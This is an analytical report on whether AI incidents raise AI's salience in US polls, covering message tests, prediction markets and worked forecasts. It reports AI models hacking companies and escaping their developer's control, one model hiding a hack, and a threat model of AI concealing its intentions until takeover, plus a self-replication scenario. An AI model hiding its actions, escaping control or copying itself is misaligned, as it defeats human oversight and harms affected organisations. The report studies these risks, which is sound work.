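Researchers could test salience directly and cheaply by showing half of a sample a news report about an AI break-in and the other half a report about something else, then asking everyone to name the country's main problem. With about 770 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share who name AI. The researchers would have to wait a week or so before asking, because anyone who had just read about AI would have it fresh in mind.

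### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

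Hoes and Gilardi's finding about immediate harms supports this ranking, although they used a different method and type of question. The ranking also fits The Argument's poll, in which most voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues.

The ranking is less certain than the abstract of Trippenbach and colleagues suggests. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make the whole theme look weaker, as happened with mental health. The method measures which message people prefer, so the message in last place could still persuade some of them. Choosing a message about jobs as the most compelling is also much easier than signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but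 rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and finding it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test can't show which of these causes is responsible. The avoidance of death is the least convincing, because terrorism and COVID-19 constantly reminded people of death and still reached about 45% in Gallup's polls. Trippenbach and colleagues also exempt nuclear war, on the grounds that people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This suggests that the lack of precedent matters more than the subject of death, and an actual AI disaster would supply a precedent.

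Their evidence on salience comes from a different survey, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Without prompting, people ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change among the most important problems. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures on modern life rather than as a problem in itself. If they are right, rapid job losses could frighten people more than an AI escaping from a laboratory, but still increase mentions of unemployment more than mentions of AI.

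### Explanations for the small response in 2026

Concern may have risen slightly in the late summer of 2026, though salience hardly did. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier and the highest since the question was first asked in March. If about 1,000 people answered each time, a three-point change could easily be sampling error. The August poll also came after the July disclosures, so any real rise since then would have more to do with later news, such as the company leaders' calls for a slowdown.

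Some people thought the July break-in was a publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called reports about OpenAI's models a marketing pitch by a company that depends on investors. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved. The timing also makes a planned stunt seem unlikely, since Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before it knew that the attackers were OpenAI's models.

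Better-informed critics accepted that the break-in was real but objected to how OpenAI had presented it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was that OpenAI had tested its models recklessly, with weak containment and too little monitoring. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel said that describing the AI as "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model, when OpenAI had told the model to look for advanced ways to break into systems. Platformer replied that looking powerful was unlikely to be worth the risk of a model the company couldn't control. The security researcher Jake Williams made a similar point in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), asking why any business would trust OpenAI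 with sensitive data again.

This scepticism could have reduced the response, because people who think a story is advertising have no reason to see a national problem in it. It could also have increased concern, since people who distrust AI companies may want more control over them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Social media comments don't measure how many Americans thought the incident was a stunt, and none of these polls included a question about it.

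A better-supported explanation is that nothing changed in people's own lives. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls in June and September by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. The June poll took place around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the comparison covers a summer in which AI models became much better at hacking.

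The polls could have missed a small increase. Epoch AI's October poll had 2,015 respondents from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses (*Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the method). If the earlier polls were about as large and 20% of people had experienced an incident in June (a figure chosen only for illustration), the share would have had to rise by at least 2.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, or 3.5 with a design effect of 2. These polls also don't measure the break-ins themselves, which affected companies rather than the public.

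Most people were also already familiar with cybercrime. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 92% said they encountered scam attempts at least once a month, and 17% had lost money to one. In February, Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. News that an AI had hacked a company may have confirmed what many people already expected, although how it happened astonished experts.

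The Iran war and rising prices gained too few mentions in Gallup's polls to have hidden a large rise in mentions of AI. They may have mattered more by taking up news coverage, so that fewer people heard about the break-ins.

| Explanation | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on people's own lives | Epoch AI/Ipsos polls found no detectable rise in personal cyber incidents | Partly: the polls did not link incidents to salience |
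| War and prices took the place of AI in people's answers | Gallup's shares for both rose | Partly: the effect was too small to explain the result |
| War and prices took the place of AI in the news | Other stories were prominent | Conjecture |
| People thought it was a publicity stunt | Comments from critics and social media users | Conjecture |
| People blamed OpenAI rather than AI | A dispute among experts over the phrase "going rogue" | Conjecture |
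| People already expected AI to cause such harm | Pew's February poll; high exposure to scams | Conjecture |

The lack of personal consequences is the most plausible of these explanations, but it can't be the only one, since the Gulf oil spill didn't affect most Americans personally either.

### The dispute over warning shots

Experts had long disagreed about whether a visible failure would lead to action against larger dangers from AI, and the July break-in gave each side new evidence. Some had predicted that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." The day after OpenAI's admission, several people told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might be that event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said it should be a wake-up call because it caused real harm with no human involved. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that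 the incident would produce regulation by itself, but saw it as one of several events that had alarmed American officials within a few months. That same week, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or switch them off, Straight Arrow reported.

The reactions in these examples came from officials and experts. They can be right about an event's effect on Washington even if the public's list of problems never changes, as happened with pipeline security after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

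*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of a disaster would change how developers behave. In its model of the AI race, each developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a higher estimate of that harm lowers both payoffs by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the model, a warning shot can even speed up the race if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A sufficiently severe event could still slow the race by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The agreement among company leaders in September 2026 seems to be only weak evidence against the model, because endorsing a slowdown requires much less of a company than slowing down.

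Many campaigners expect an AI event to confuse the public unless people already understand what it would mean. They imagine an AI system causing deaths in many hospitals at once. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the cause, the public would have moved on. On this view, a warning shot works only on people who already know what would count as evidence of danger and what should be done about it, so campaigners need to do most of their work before an event.

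The reaction to the July attack partly supports them. Investigators identified the cause within days, which is better than this group feared, but people drew opposite lessons from the attack. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese open model because American models refused to help analyse the attack. Its chief executive concluded that defenders need models without such restrictions, while Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models. Preparing the public might not have prevented this disagreement, though, since it was between experts.

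Other researchers have argued that there may never be a useful warning shot. A system too weak to do serious damage would frighten nobody, and one strong enough to take control might hide its intentions until it could succeed. That would leave only a narrow range of ability in which a system could fail visibly. The usual reply is that AI abilities are uneven, so a system might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether it will get caught. It could also do frightening harm without trying to take control.

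The 2026 incidents support the reply, because models broke into companies and people found out. They do not refute the weaker argument that detection will get harder as models improve. OpenAI took days to notice what its models had done, and in another case Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to hide a hack. If companies fix the failures they can see, the remaining failures will tend to be hard to detect.

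A fourth group expects opinion to change gradually, through many smaller failures, job losses and public statements rather than one decisive event. Some also think politicians might act without any disaster, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten their own lives. They compare this to how quickly governments understood nuclear weapons. An event may also move opinion without doing harm. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that product launches such as ChatGPT's can work as focusing events, because they prompt people to discuss how a technology will affect them. Pew's figures fit this, since the largest known rise in concern about AI followed a product launch.

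These groups also disagree less than they seem to, because they define a warning shot differently. A strict definition requires an event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics, and hardly any event in history would qualify. A looser definition requires only that the event give officials a reason to act, and what happened in July 2026 may already have done that.

The gradual view gives the clearest prediction about polls. If it is right, Gallup's technology category should rise by about a point at a time over many months, without a jump after any single event. Gallup's readings from August to October 2026 are consistent with the start of such a rise, but also with no further change.

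## Published forecasts of AI's place among public concerns

If public concern about AI grows by about a percentage point at a time, a few percent of Americans might name technology as the country's main problem by the 2028 election. Forecasters who follow AI closely have usually expected a larger share. Most of their forecasts are for 2028, but some were for 2025, which has already passed.

### How the forecasts for 2025 did

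Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group, invited people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. One question was what share of Americans Gallup would record under "advancement of computers/technology" at the end of the year. The median forecast was 2%, more than four times the share at the time, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). That forecast was about three times the actual year-end share, which was 0.625% according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

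The outcome looks more precise than it is. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a market where people could bet on the same question, gives the rule for settling it: the average of Gallup's last four monthly figures. Three months at 0.5% and one at 1% average 0.625%, so the organisers seem to have counted each of Gallup's asterisks (shares below 0.5%) as a full 0.5%. If they had used 0.25%, the outcome would have been about 0.44%. Three asterisks and a zero would likewise give their starting figure of 0.38%. The apparent rise during 2025 could have come from a few respondents.

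The 421 forecasters were mostly junior people in AI, recruited largely through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to Epoch AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who are known for expecting very fast progress, did better than most on this question, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, although people with such views could easily overestimate how soon the public would share their alarm. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Some of those who went above 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to sharply increase public attention.

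The forecasters were better at judging their own uncertainty. Of the 111 who gave a valid range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, 73% gave one that did, compared with only 58% for the revenue of AI companies.

Forecasts from smaller groups were more accurate. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team posted a version of the question on Metaculus in February 2025, and the estimate from ten forecasters was 1.24% (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2025)), still about twice the outcome. In December 2024, Manifold's market gave a 49% chance that the figure would be 1% or less and a 34% chance that it would be more than 2%.

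Most Manifold markets use play money, and small ones can have strange odds. In December 2025, the page for *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* listed three markets on whether technology would reach a given share in Gallup's poll before the end of the year. The odds were 22% for reaching 1%, 12% for 2% and 11% for 5%. Gallup's December poll showed technology at 1%. The other two odds imply that if technology reached 2%, it would almost certainly reach 5%, which makes no sense with so little of the year left.

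### Forecasts of Gallup's figure in 2026 and 2028

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated how prominent an issue AI would become that year. In January 2026 she forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 1% and a 20% chance of more than 7%. Gallup's figure was 1% in each poll from August to October, at the bottom of her 1% to 7% range.

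In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that by early March her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative. AI therefore improved faster than she expected, while its salience stayed near the low end of what she had forecast for it. This is some evidence against assuming that technical progress will lead to public attention.

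AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, and responses closed on January 25. One question on public opinion uses a YouGov poll to measure the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite. The previous result was −11 points. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave a 61% chance that the last poll of 2026 would be below −10. That question measures attitudes to AI, not its salience.

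The most useful forecast for later years is Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), which estimates the share who will consider it the most important problem in January 2028. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and scores them afterwards. The question opened on June 14, 2025, and between August and October the estimate stood at 19.3%, from 136 forecasters. By July 3, 2026, it had fallen to 11.7%, from 96. Some of the fall may have come from people with high forecasts dropping out rather than from anyone changing their mind. The later estimate came 13 days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so it doesn't include any reaction to the break-ins.

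Both estimates are surprisingly high, though still below the 22% to 32% that AI would probably need to become the top concern. For questions like this, Metaculus normally reports the median, which forecasters think the result is equally likely to land above or below. A small chance of an AI disaster would raise the average forecast a lot but hardly affect the median. With a median of 11.7%, the forecasters as a group must have thought a more than tenfold rise was about as likely as not.

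A sudden event alone could hardly justify that median. Suppose an attack led 40% of Americans to name AI, and mentions then halved every four weeks, roughly as they did after past terrorist attacks. The share would fall to about 10% after eight weeks, so the attack would have to happen in late 2027 for the share to still be above 11.7% in January 2028. An earlier attack would keep the share that high only if it caused a large, lasting rise, as September 11 did. The median makes more sense if forecasters expected gradual harm, such as job losses, or a long series of incidents.

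Metaculus users' reasons for a lower figure were mostly about competition from other issues. They said that the public was focused on the economy, immigration and the government, and that even the biggest issues had fairly low shares, such as 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation, although people could name more than one. At 11.7%, AI would rank among those issues. They also noted that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% "despite the last three years". If these forecasters overestimated the share by as much as those in the 2025 survey did, the result in January 2028 would be a little under 4%. One past question is a weak basis for that correction, especially since the two groups of forecasters were different, but they seem more likely than not to have erred in the same direction.

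An older Metaculus question asks when concern about AI will "go mainstream" in the United States. In a version that also depended on whether AI came up in the 2024 presidential debates, the median forecast was April 4, 2026, with a 50% chance that it would happen between July 2025 and June 2027 (Metaculus, 2023). Whether that was a good forecast depends on what counts as mainstream, because by September 2026 concern about AI was widespread but its salience was still very low.

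### Why Manifold's odds for 2028 are so high

Manifold has several markets on AI's political importance in 2028, and their odds are much higher than Gallup's figures would suggest.

| Question about 2028 | What settles it | Odds of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be among voters' top five issues? | Gallup's list of issues, ranked by the share calling each "extremely" or "very" important | 51% (September 2024), 73% (April 2026), 64% (May 2026) |
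| Will AI rank at least as high as abortion in answers to Gallup's open question? | Gallup's "most important problem" results | 51% (December 2024), 75% (April 2026), 60% (May 2026) |
| Will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion? | The judgement of the blogger Scott Alexander | 53% (September 2024), 77% (December 2025), 82% (March 2026) |

In April 2026, traders also gave AI a 52% chance of being a top-three issue. All of these odds predate the July disclosures.

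Much of the difference arises because Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* uses a closed-list question, on which voters can rate every issue as important. Before the 2024 election, Gallup (2024) asked voters to rate 22 issues, and education (85%) and terrorism and national security (83%) both made the top five. But Binksmith and colleagues note that in April 2025, only 2% of Americans named education and 1% named terrorism on Gallup's open question. AI could likewise become a top-five issue under Manifold's rule even if hardly anyone named it unprompted.

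Reaching the top five would still be hard. The fifth-ranked issue in 2024 scored 79%, while climate change, which most Americans also worry about to some degree, scored only 50%. Gallup would also have to add AI, which was not among the 22 issues. The result might then depend on the wording. "Keeping AI under human control", which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise, could reach the top five even if "artificial intelligence" did not. Manifold's rule would accept either wording, since it also counts job losses and autonomous weapons.

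The comparison with abortion on Gallup's open question is even easier for AI to meet, because only 1% named abortion in April 2025. AI had the same share in October 2026, so if abortion stayed at 1%, AI could satisfy this market in 2028 without gaining a point. Abortion had also become less prominent in AP-NORC's polling. In December 2025, 4% of Americans mentioned abortion or women's rights when asked to name up to five problems for the government to work on, down from 16% a year earlier.

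Alexander will resolve Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* by weighing how much people talk about AI and abortion in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the political conversation each issue takes up. The result doesn't depend on a poll. In December 2025 he wrote that, if one survey was to be taken seriously, AI was already the bigger issue, and that he had been wrong in 2023 to give this only a 20% chance. One trader objected that people chose AI in that survey because it was on the list. Without a list, the trader guessed, about 1% would name AI and 10% abortion. The guess about AI was accurate, but the one about abortion was far too high. A few months later, another trader commented in Manifold's market that abortion has single-issue voters and AI doesn't, which seems a better objection.

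This market had attracted about 2,600 traders by March 2026, while the top-five market had 56 a month later. The best-known forecast is therefore the one whose outcome is hardest to check, and its 82% is very weak evidence of what Gallup will find.

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025), Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that AI would be at least as big an issue as abortion by the end of 2028, but a 45% chance that AI or automation would be a top-five issue for voters. They thought AI would probably miss the top five even though they gave a 65% chance that AI companies would develop systems able to work like remote employees by the end of 2027.

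### Predictions that rest on jobs and daily life

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire argues that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire wrote it in the spring of 2026 or shortly after, before the July disclosures, and acknowledged that most Americans would probably find the claim absurd. McGuire starts from an estimate that AI capabilities have doubled about every four months since 2024. Eight more doublings by the election would make the best models roughly 250 times as capable. McGuire expects this to cause job losses, make hacking and biological attacks easier, and let the government monitor its citizens cheaply. Because AI is already unpopular, McGuire predicts that voters will demand political action once these changes affect them personally.

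McGuire's forecast relies mainly on gradual harm rather than one dramatic event, which avoids the problem of attention fading within weeks. But the link between capability and salience is weak. At the rate McGuire uses, models became about 250 times as capable between early 2024 and autumn 2026, while the share of Americans naming technology rose from under 0.5% to 1%. The next eight doublings could matter much more than the last eight if they take AI past the point where employers can replace large numbers of workers. The prediction therefore depends on when AI reaches that point, which the doubling rate doesn't determine.

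Polling by Blue Rose Research, pollster David Shor's firm, gives the best reason to think that even modest job losses could have a large political effect. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and a similar share worried about young people finding fewer openings. If unemployment rose by only a percentage point or two, the great majority of these people would keep their jobs, but they might see the layoffs as the start of something they already feared. Voters also seem unlikely to accept reassurance, since the message that AI "will not cause widespread job losses" had a net trust rating of −41.

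In the same polling, 55% agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. Politicians would therefore have someone to blame, which they mostly lack when a recession has many causes. But Blue Rose's other results on job losses suggested that its questions may have produced some of this worry. The firm ranked AI above abortion, guns and climate change in importance, but below most of the issues on its list.

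Job losses could also make McGuire's election prediction correct without making AI the top concern in Gallup's poll, since many voters might name unemployment and still choose a candidate who promises to tax AI companies. Someone forecasting Metaculus's question would need to estimate how many people would name AI instead of unemployment.

The 2026 midterms have already tested similar predictions. In March 2026, Nathan Sanders and Schneier predicted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that AI would become a key issue for voters. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI would become "a kitchen-table issue" for the first time, through its effects on prices, jobs and political power. Traders on Manifold were less sure, and their odds of AI being a central issue in the midterms fell from 63% in April to 49% in May.

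GZERO Media was right that AI would reach voters through everyday matters, at least on data centres, but AI wasn't the top issue in any of the autumn polls of voters' priorities. Neither article set a threshold for what would count as a key or kitchen-table issue, so supporters and critics of the forecasts can each find a poll that supports their view.

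## Building a forecast for four kinds of event

A useful forecast starts by fixing the poll, the threshold and the date. Nobody can score a prediction that AI will become "a key issue", because no poll result would clearly prove it wrong. For example, one could predict that if a particular event happens in 2027, AI will have the largest single share of answers in at least one of Gallup's monthly tables over the next twelve months. A 24-month window is fairer for job losses, which build up slowly.

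The events need firm definitions too. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' vague ideas about AI warning shots into questions that a judge could settle. One question resolves as yes only if an AI system that cost over $5 million does something like hacking or spreading copies of itself, and developers then have to try to disable or destroy it. The cut-offs below are assumptions that serve the same purpose.

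1. **Disclosed replication.** A developer or government confirms that an AI system copied itself to computers outside its owner's control and ran there for at least a day. Nobody dies, and public services keep working.
2. **Disruption.** An AI system, largely without human direction, interrupts payments or electricity for at least five million Americans for three to ten days. Fewer than ten people die.
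3. **Deadly attack.** At least 100 people die in the United States, and federal investigators conclude that AI made the attack possible.
4. **Job losses.** The US unemployment rate rises by at least two percentage points within a year, and most people in a national poll call AI the main cause.

Setting the baseline is the easiest step. In October 2026, AI was at 1% and the government was first at 26%. Gallup also found the government first in every month from November 2024 to December 2025. It would be unwise to assume that the leading answer will happen to be weak when an AI event occurs.

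### Choosing reference classes

Forecasters who take the *outside view* start from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the current case. In *The outside view*, Collins describes a version by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The forecaster picks a class of similar cases, finds out how widely their outcomes varied, and decides where the new case belongs in that range.

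Choosing a reference class is the hard part. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one class and comparing the statistics. The forecast is probably about right if they agree, but otherwise needs more thought.

Some evidence suggests that past cases help even when they are few. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided, the experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 46% when they described similar past conflicts and an administrator derived the forecast from those conflicts. It was 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Predicting a decision is a different task from predicting a poll, so these percentages don't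 show how accurate a forecast of AI's share would be.

### The peak after a replication or a disruption

Two numbers determine how high AI would go:

AI's peak = baseline + extra mentions × AI's part of them

The extra mentions are all the new answers the event produces per 100 people, whichever category Gallup puts them in. AI has to overtake both the government and any other category the event has raised.

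For disclosed replication, the closest cases are the break-ins of 2026, which added less than two points. Ebola in 2014 reached 5%, and the failed airliner bombing of 2009 reached 8%. If copies of the system kept spreading for weeks while engineers failed to stop them, which is much less likely, the Gulf oil spill would be a better comparison. Even if AI gained the same 17 points as the spill, it would reach only 18%, below the 22% that is the least it would plausibly need to rank first.

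Different reference classes for a disruption give different forecasts. One is sudden blackouts, which barely affect public concern. Spain lost power nationwide on April 28, 2025, and the state polling institute, CIS, interviewed 4,018 people on May 5–8, according to El Cronista's *Una encuesta muestra datos que preocupan al Gobierno*. In CIS's *Barómetro de mayo 2025* (2025), where people could name three national problems in their own words, 1.6% named energy prices or an energy crisis and 1.3% named infrastructure. Even if the blackout caused all of those answers, it raised the combined share by less than three percentage points.

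The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada also seems to have done little to raise public concern about energy. Less than four weeks later, Carlson listed problems named by as few as 5% of respondents, and energy was not among them. The following March, Gallup's *Energy Not Fueling Public Concern* remarked that "memories tend to be short".

A longer energy shortage had a much larger effect. In spring 2001, California was having rolling blackouts and petrol prices were rising nationally. Gallup found that mentions of energy rose from 3% in April to 21% in May. "Lack of energy sources" accounted for 12 percentage points of that total and fuel prices for the other 9. That made energy shortages the largest single category, ahead of the economy in general at 10%. After an AI event, AI could also rank first with 12% in a year when no other problem was named more often, but in 2026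 other problems were.

A power or payments outage of three to ten days falls between these classes, probably nearer the blackouts. A range of 0 to 18 extra mentions covers both classes. AI might get a quarter to three-quarters of those mentions, since people could also blame hackers, banks or the power company, but this share is an assumption. AI's likely peak is therefore 1% to 10%.

### The peak after a deadly attack

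Among modern attacks on American soil, only September 11 and the Oklahoma City bombing killed enough people to meet the definition, and Gallup has monthly data only for September 11. The rest of the range has to come from smaller attacks. The attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015 raised Gallup's figure for terrorism by 13 points, and September 11 raised it by 46.

In December 2015, guns accounted for about a quarter of the points that guns and terrorism gained together. AI's share could be smaller or much larger, so the table uses three ways of dividing the blame and three sizes of response. The percentages in brackets are the assumed chances of each.

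| Extra mentions | AI gets 15% of them (40%) | AI gets 35% (35%) | AI gets 65% (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (30%) | 3.3% | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| 30 points (40%) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| 50 points (30%) | 8.5% | 18.5% | 33.5% |

AI passes the government's 26% only in the bottom right cell, which has a probability of 30% × 25%, or 7.5%. A large shock would probably also lower the government's share, perhaps to 20%, its level in April 2020. AI would then roughly tie with the government in the cell above. Giving AI a 50% chance of passing the government there adds five percentage points, for a total of 12.5%. About 10% is a reasonable middle figure.

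### The peak after job losses

Unemployment has often been a leading answer. Gallup's *Unemployment Solidifies Position as Most Important Problem* (2011) reports that 35% of respondents named it in February 2011, when the unemployment rate was in the 9% range, and 41% in October 1983. The share can also rise quickly without a new wave of layoffs. Gallup's *Unemployment Re-Emerges as Most Important Problem in U.S* (2011) reports a rise from 29% in August to 39% in a September poll taken just after President Obama presented a jobs plan to Congress.

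A two-point rise in unemployment might still leave the rate well below 9%. People also don't always name unemployment when it rises. Only 3% did in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. More people would name AI if they saw it as the cause of the rise, as they named the virus then.

If jobs and AI together gained 45 points, AI would need at least 56% of those points to pass 26%. If there is a 30% chance of a response that large, and a 40% chance that AI then gets that much of it, the chance of AI passing 26% this way is 12%. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, and the true figure could easily be 5% or 25%.

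### Adjusting for the features of an event

Forecasters use the checklist of features, such as personal exposure and clear responsibility, after choosing a reference class. The main danger is counting the same feature twice, so they should adjust the estimate only for features that set the event apart from its class. For example, a forecaster who chose terrorist attacks as the class because many people died should not then raise the estimate because of the deaths.

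A party split can limit how high concern peaks. In March and April of one year, mentions of guns in Gallup's polling rose from 3% to 18% among Democrats and from 1% to 4% among independents, but stayed at about 1% among Republicans. If a third of the public reacted strongly to an AI event and 40% of them named AI, compared with 10% of everyone else, the national figure would be only 20%. Leaders of both parties would therefore have to treat the event as an AI problem, or nearly so, for AI to become the most-named problem.

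If a deadly attack happens without a human ordering it, the forecaster should shift probability towards the table's right-hand column, where AI gets more of the blame.

### How long a peak lasts, and whether a poll would catch it

Take an event that raises AI from 1% to 30%, with a lasting rise of three points and a half-life of three months. All of these numbers are assumptions. The temporary rise is 30 − 1 − 3 = 26 points, so the decay formula gives

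share after t months = 4 + 26 × 2^(−t/3)

AI stays ahead of the government's 26% as long as the second term is above 22, which lasts for 3 × log₂(26/22) = 0.72 months, or about three weeks. The lead is much shorter than the three-month half-life because AI starts only four points above the government.

A monthly poll could miss those three weeks. The July interviews in Gallup (2026) ran from the 1st to the 19th. Suppose the event happened on July 10, and Gallup interviewed again from August 1 to 20, with calls spread evenly over both periods. Nearly half of the July respondents would have answered before the event, so Gallup would report about 16% for July. AI would fall below 26% around the end of July, and the August poll would show 24%. AI would never rank first in Gallup's results, and concern would appear to grow from July to August when it was shrinking.

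With the best timing, just before interviewing starts, the poll would show 28%, a two-point lead over the government that is well within sampling error.

Faster polls can help date a peak in concern. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,685 citizens in three days, November 9–11. Respondents choose the most important issue from a list, so the share isn't comparable with Gallup's, but polls this fast would still show a burst of concern lasting three weeks.

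This correction for timing applies to a peak the forecaster has imagined, such as the 30% here. A peak taken from Gallup's records needs less correction. Gallup measured the 46% for terrorism a month after September 11, so that figure already includes a delay.

### The four forecasts

The inputs differ greatly in quality. In this table, "measured" means a poll gives the number directly, "borrowed" means it comes from a past case, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

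| Input | Replication | Disruption | Deadly attack | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1%, measured | 1%, measured | 1%, measured | 1%, measured |
| Government's share | 26%, measured | 26%, measured | 26%, measured | 26%, measured |
| Extra mentions | 0–7 points, borrowed from the 2026 break-ins, Ebola and the 2009 airliner plot | 0–18 points, borrowed from blackouts and the 2001 energy shortage | 15–50 points, borrowed from 2015 and September 11; chances assumed | 10–45 points, borrowed from unemployment in 2011; chances assumed |
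| AI's part | Over half, assumed | 25–75%, assumed | 15–65%, borrowed from guns in 2015, then widened | 15–65%, assumed |
| Half-life | 3 weeks, borrowed from Ebola | 3 weeks, borrowed from the oil spill and Katrina | 4 weeks, borrowed from terrorism | Little decline while losses continue, borrowed from 2007 to 2013 |
| Lasting rise | 0–1 point, assumed | 0–1 point, borrowed from Katrina | A quarter of AI's rise, assumed | Most of it for a year or more, borrowed from 2007 to 2013 |

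Evidence from Spain also supports a small lasting rise after a disaster. Floods killed more than 200 people there in October 2024, and by the following May, 0.5% of CIS respondents named the floods or other natural disasters.

The results follow. The peak ranges are meant to contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

| Event | AI's peak | Chance of becoming the top concern | Time at the top, if it gets there | Confidence |
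|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed replication | 1–5% | Under 1% | Days to three weeks | Fairly high |
| Disruption | 1–10% | About 2% | One to three weeks | Moderate |
| Deadly attack | 3–21% | About 10% | Two to five weeks | Low |
| Job losses | 3–25% | About 12% | Three to twelve months | Low |

The time at the top for the deadly attack comes from the 33.5% cell. With a half-life of four weeks, AI would stay above 26% for about two weeks, or above 20% for nearly five. The time for job losses is mostly a guess based on how long the financial crisis held people's attention.

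The confidence column shows how many close past cases there are, not how sure anyone feels, because feeling sure can be a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports a study in which experts' 68 high-confidence forecasts of conflicts were right 28% of the time and their 35 low-confidence ones 41%.

### Combining the forecasts with the chances of each event

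These forecasts are all conditional on an event happening. To estimate the overall chance that AI becomes the top concern, the forecaster also needs the chance of each event. The event probabilities below are invented to show the method and are not estimates.

Suppose the separate chances for 2027 are 2% for a deadly attack, 6% for job losses, 10% for a disruption and 40% for disclosed replication. The chance of at least one event is lower than their 58% total, because more than one could happen in the same year. For example, a system that copies itself might also shut down a power grid. To avoid counting such a year twice, the forecaster can assign each possible version of 2027 only to the first row that describes it.

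| What happens in 2027 | Chance of this (invented) | Chance that AI then leads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly attack | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Job losses, no attack | 6% | 12% | 0.72% |
| Disruption, neither of the above | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Replication only | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| None of these | 54% | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.05% |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.3% |

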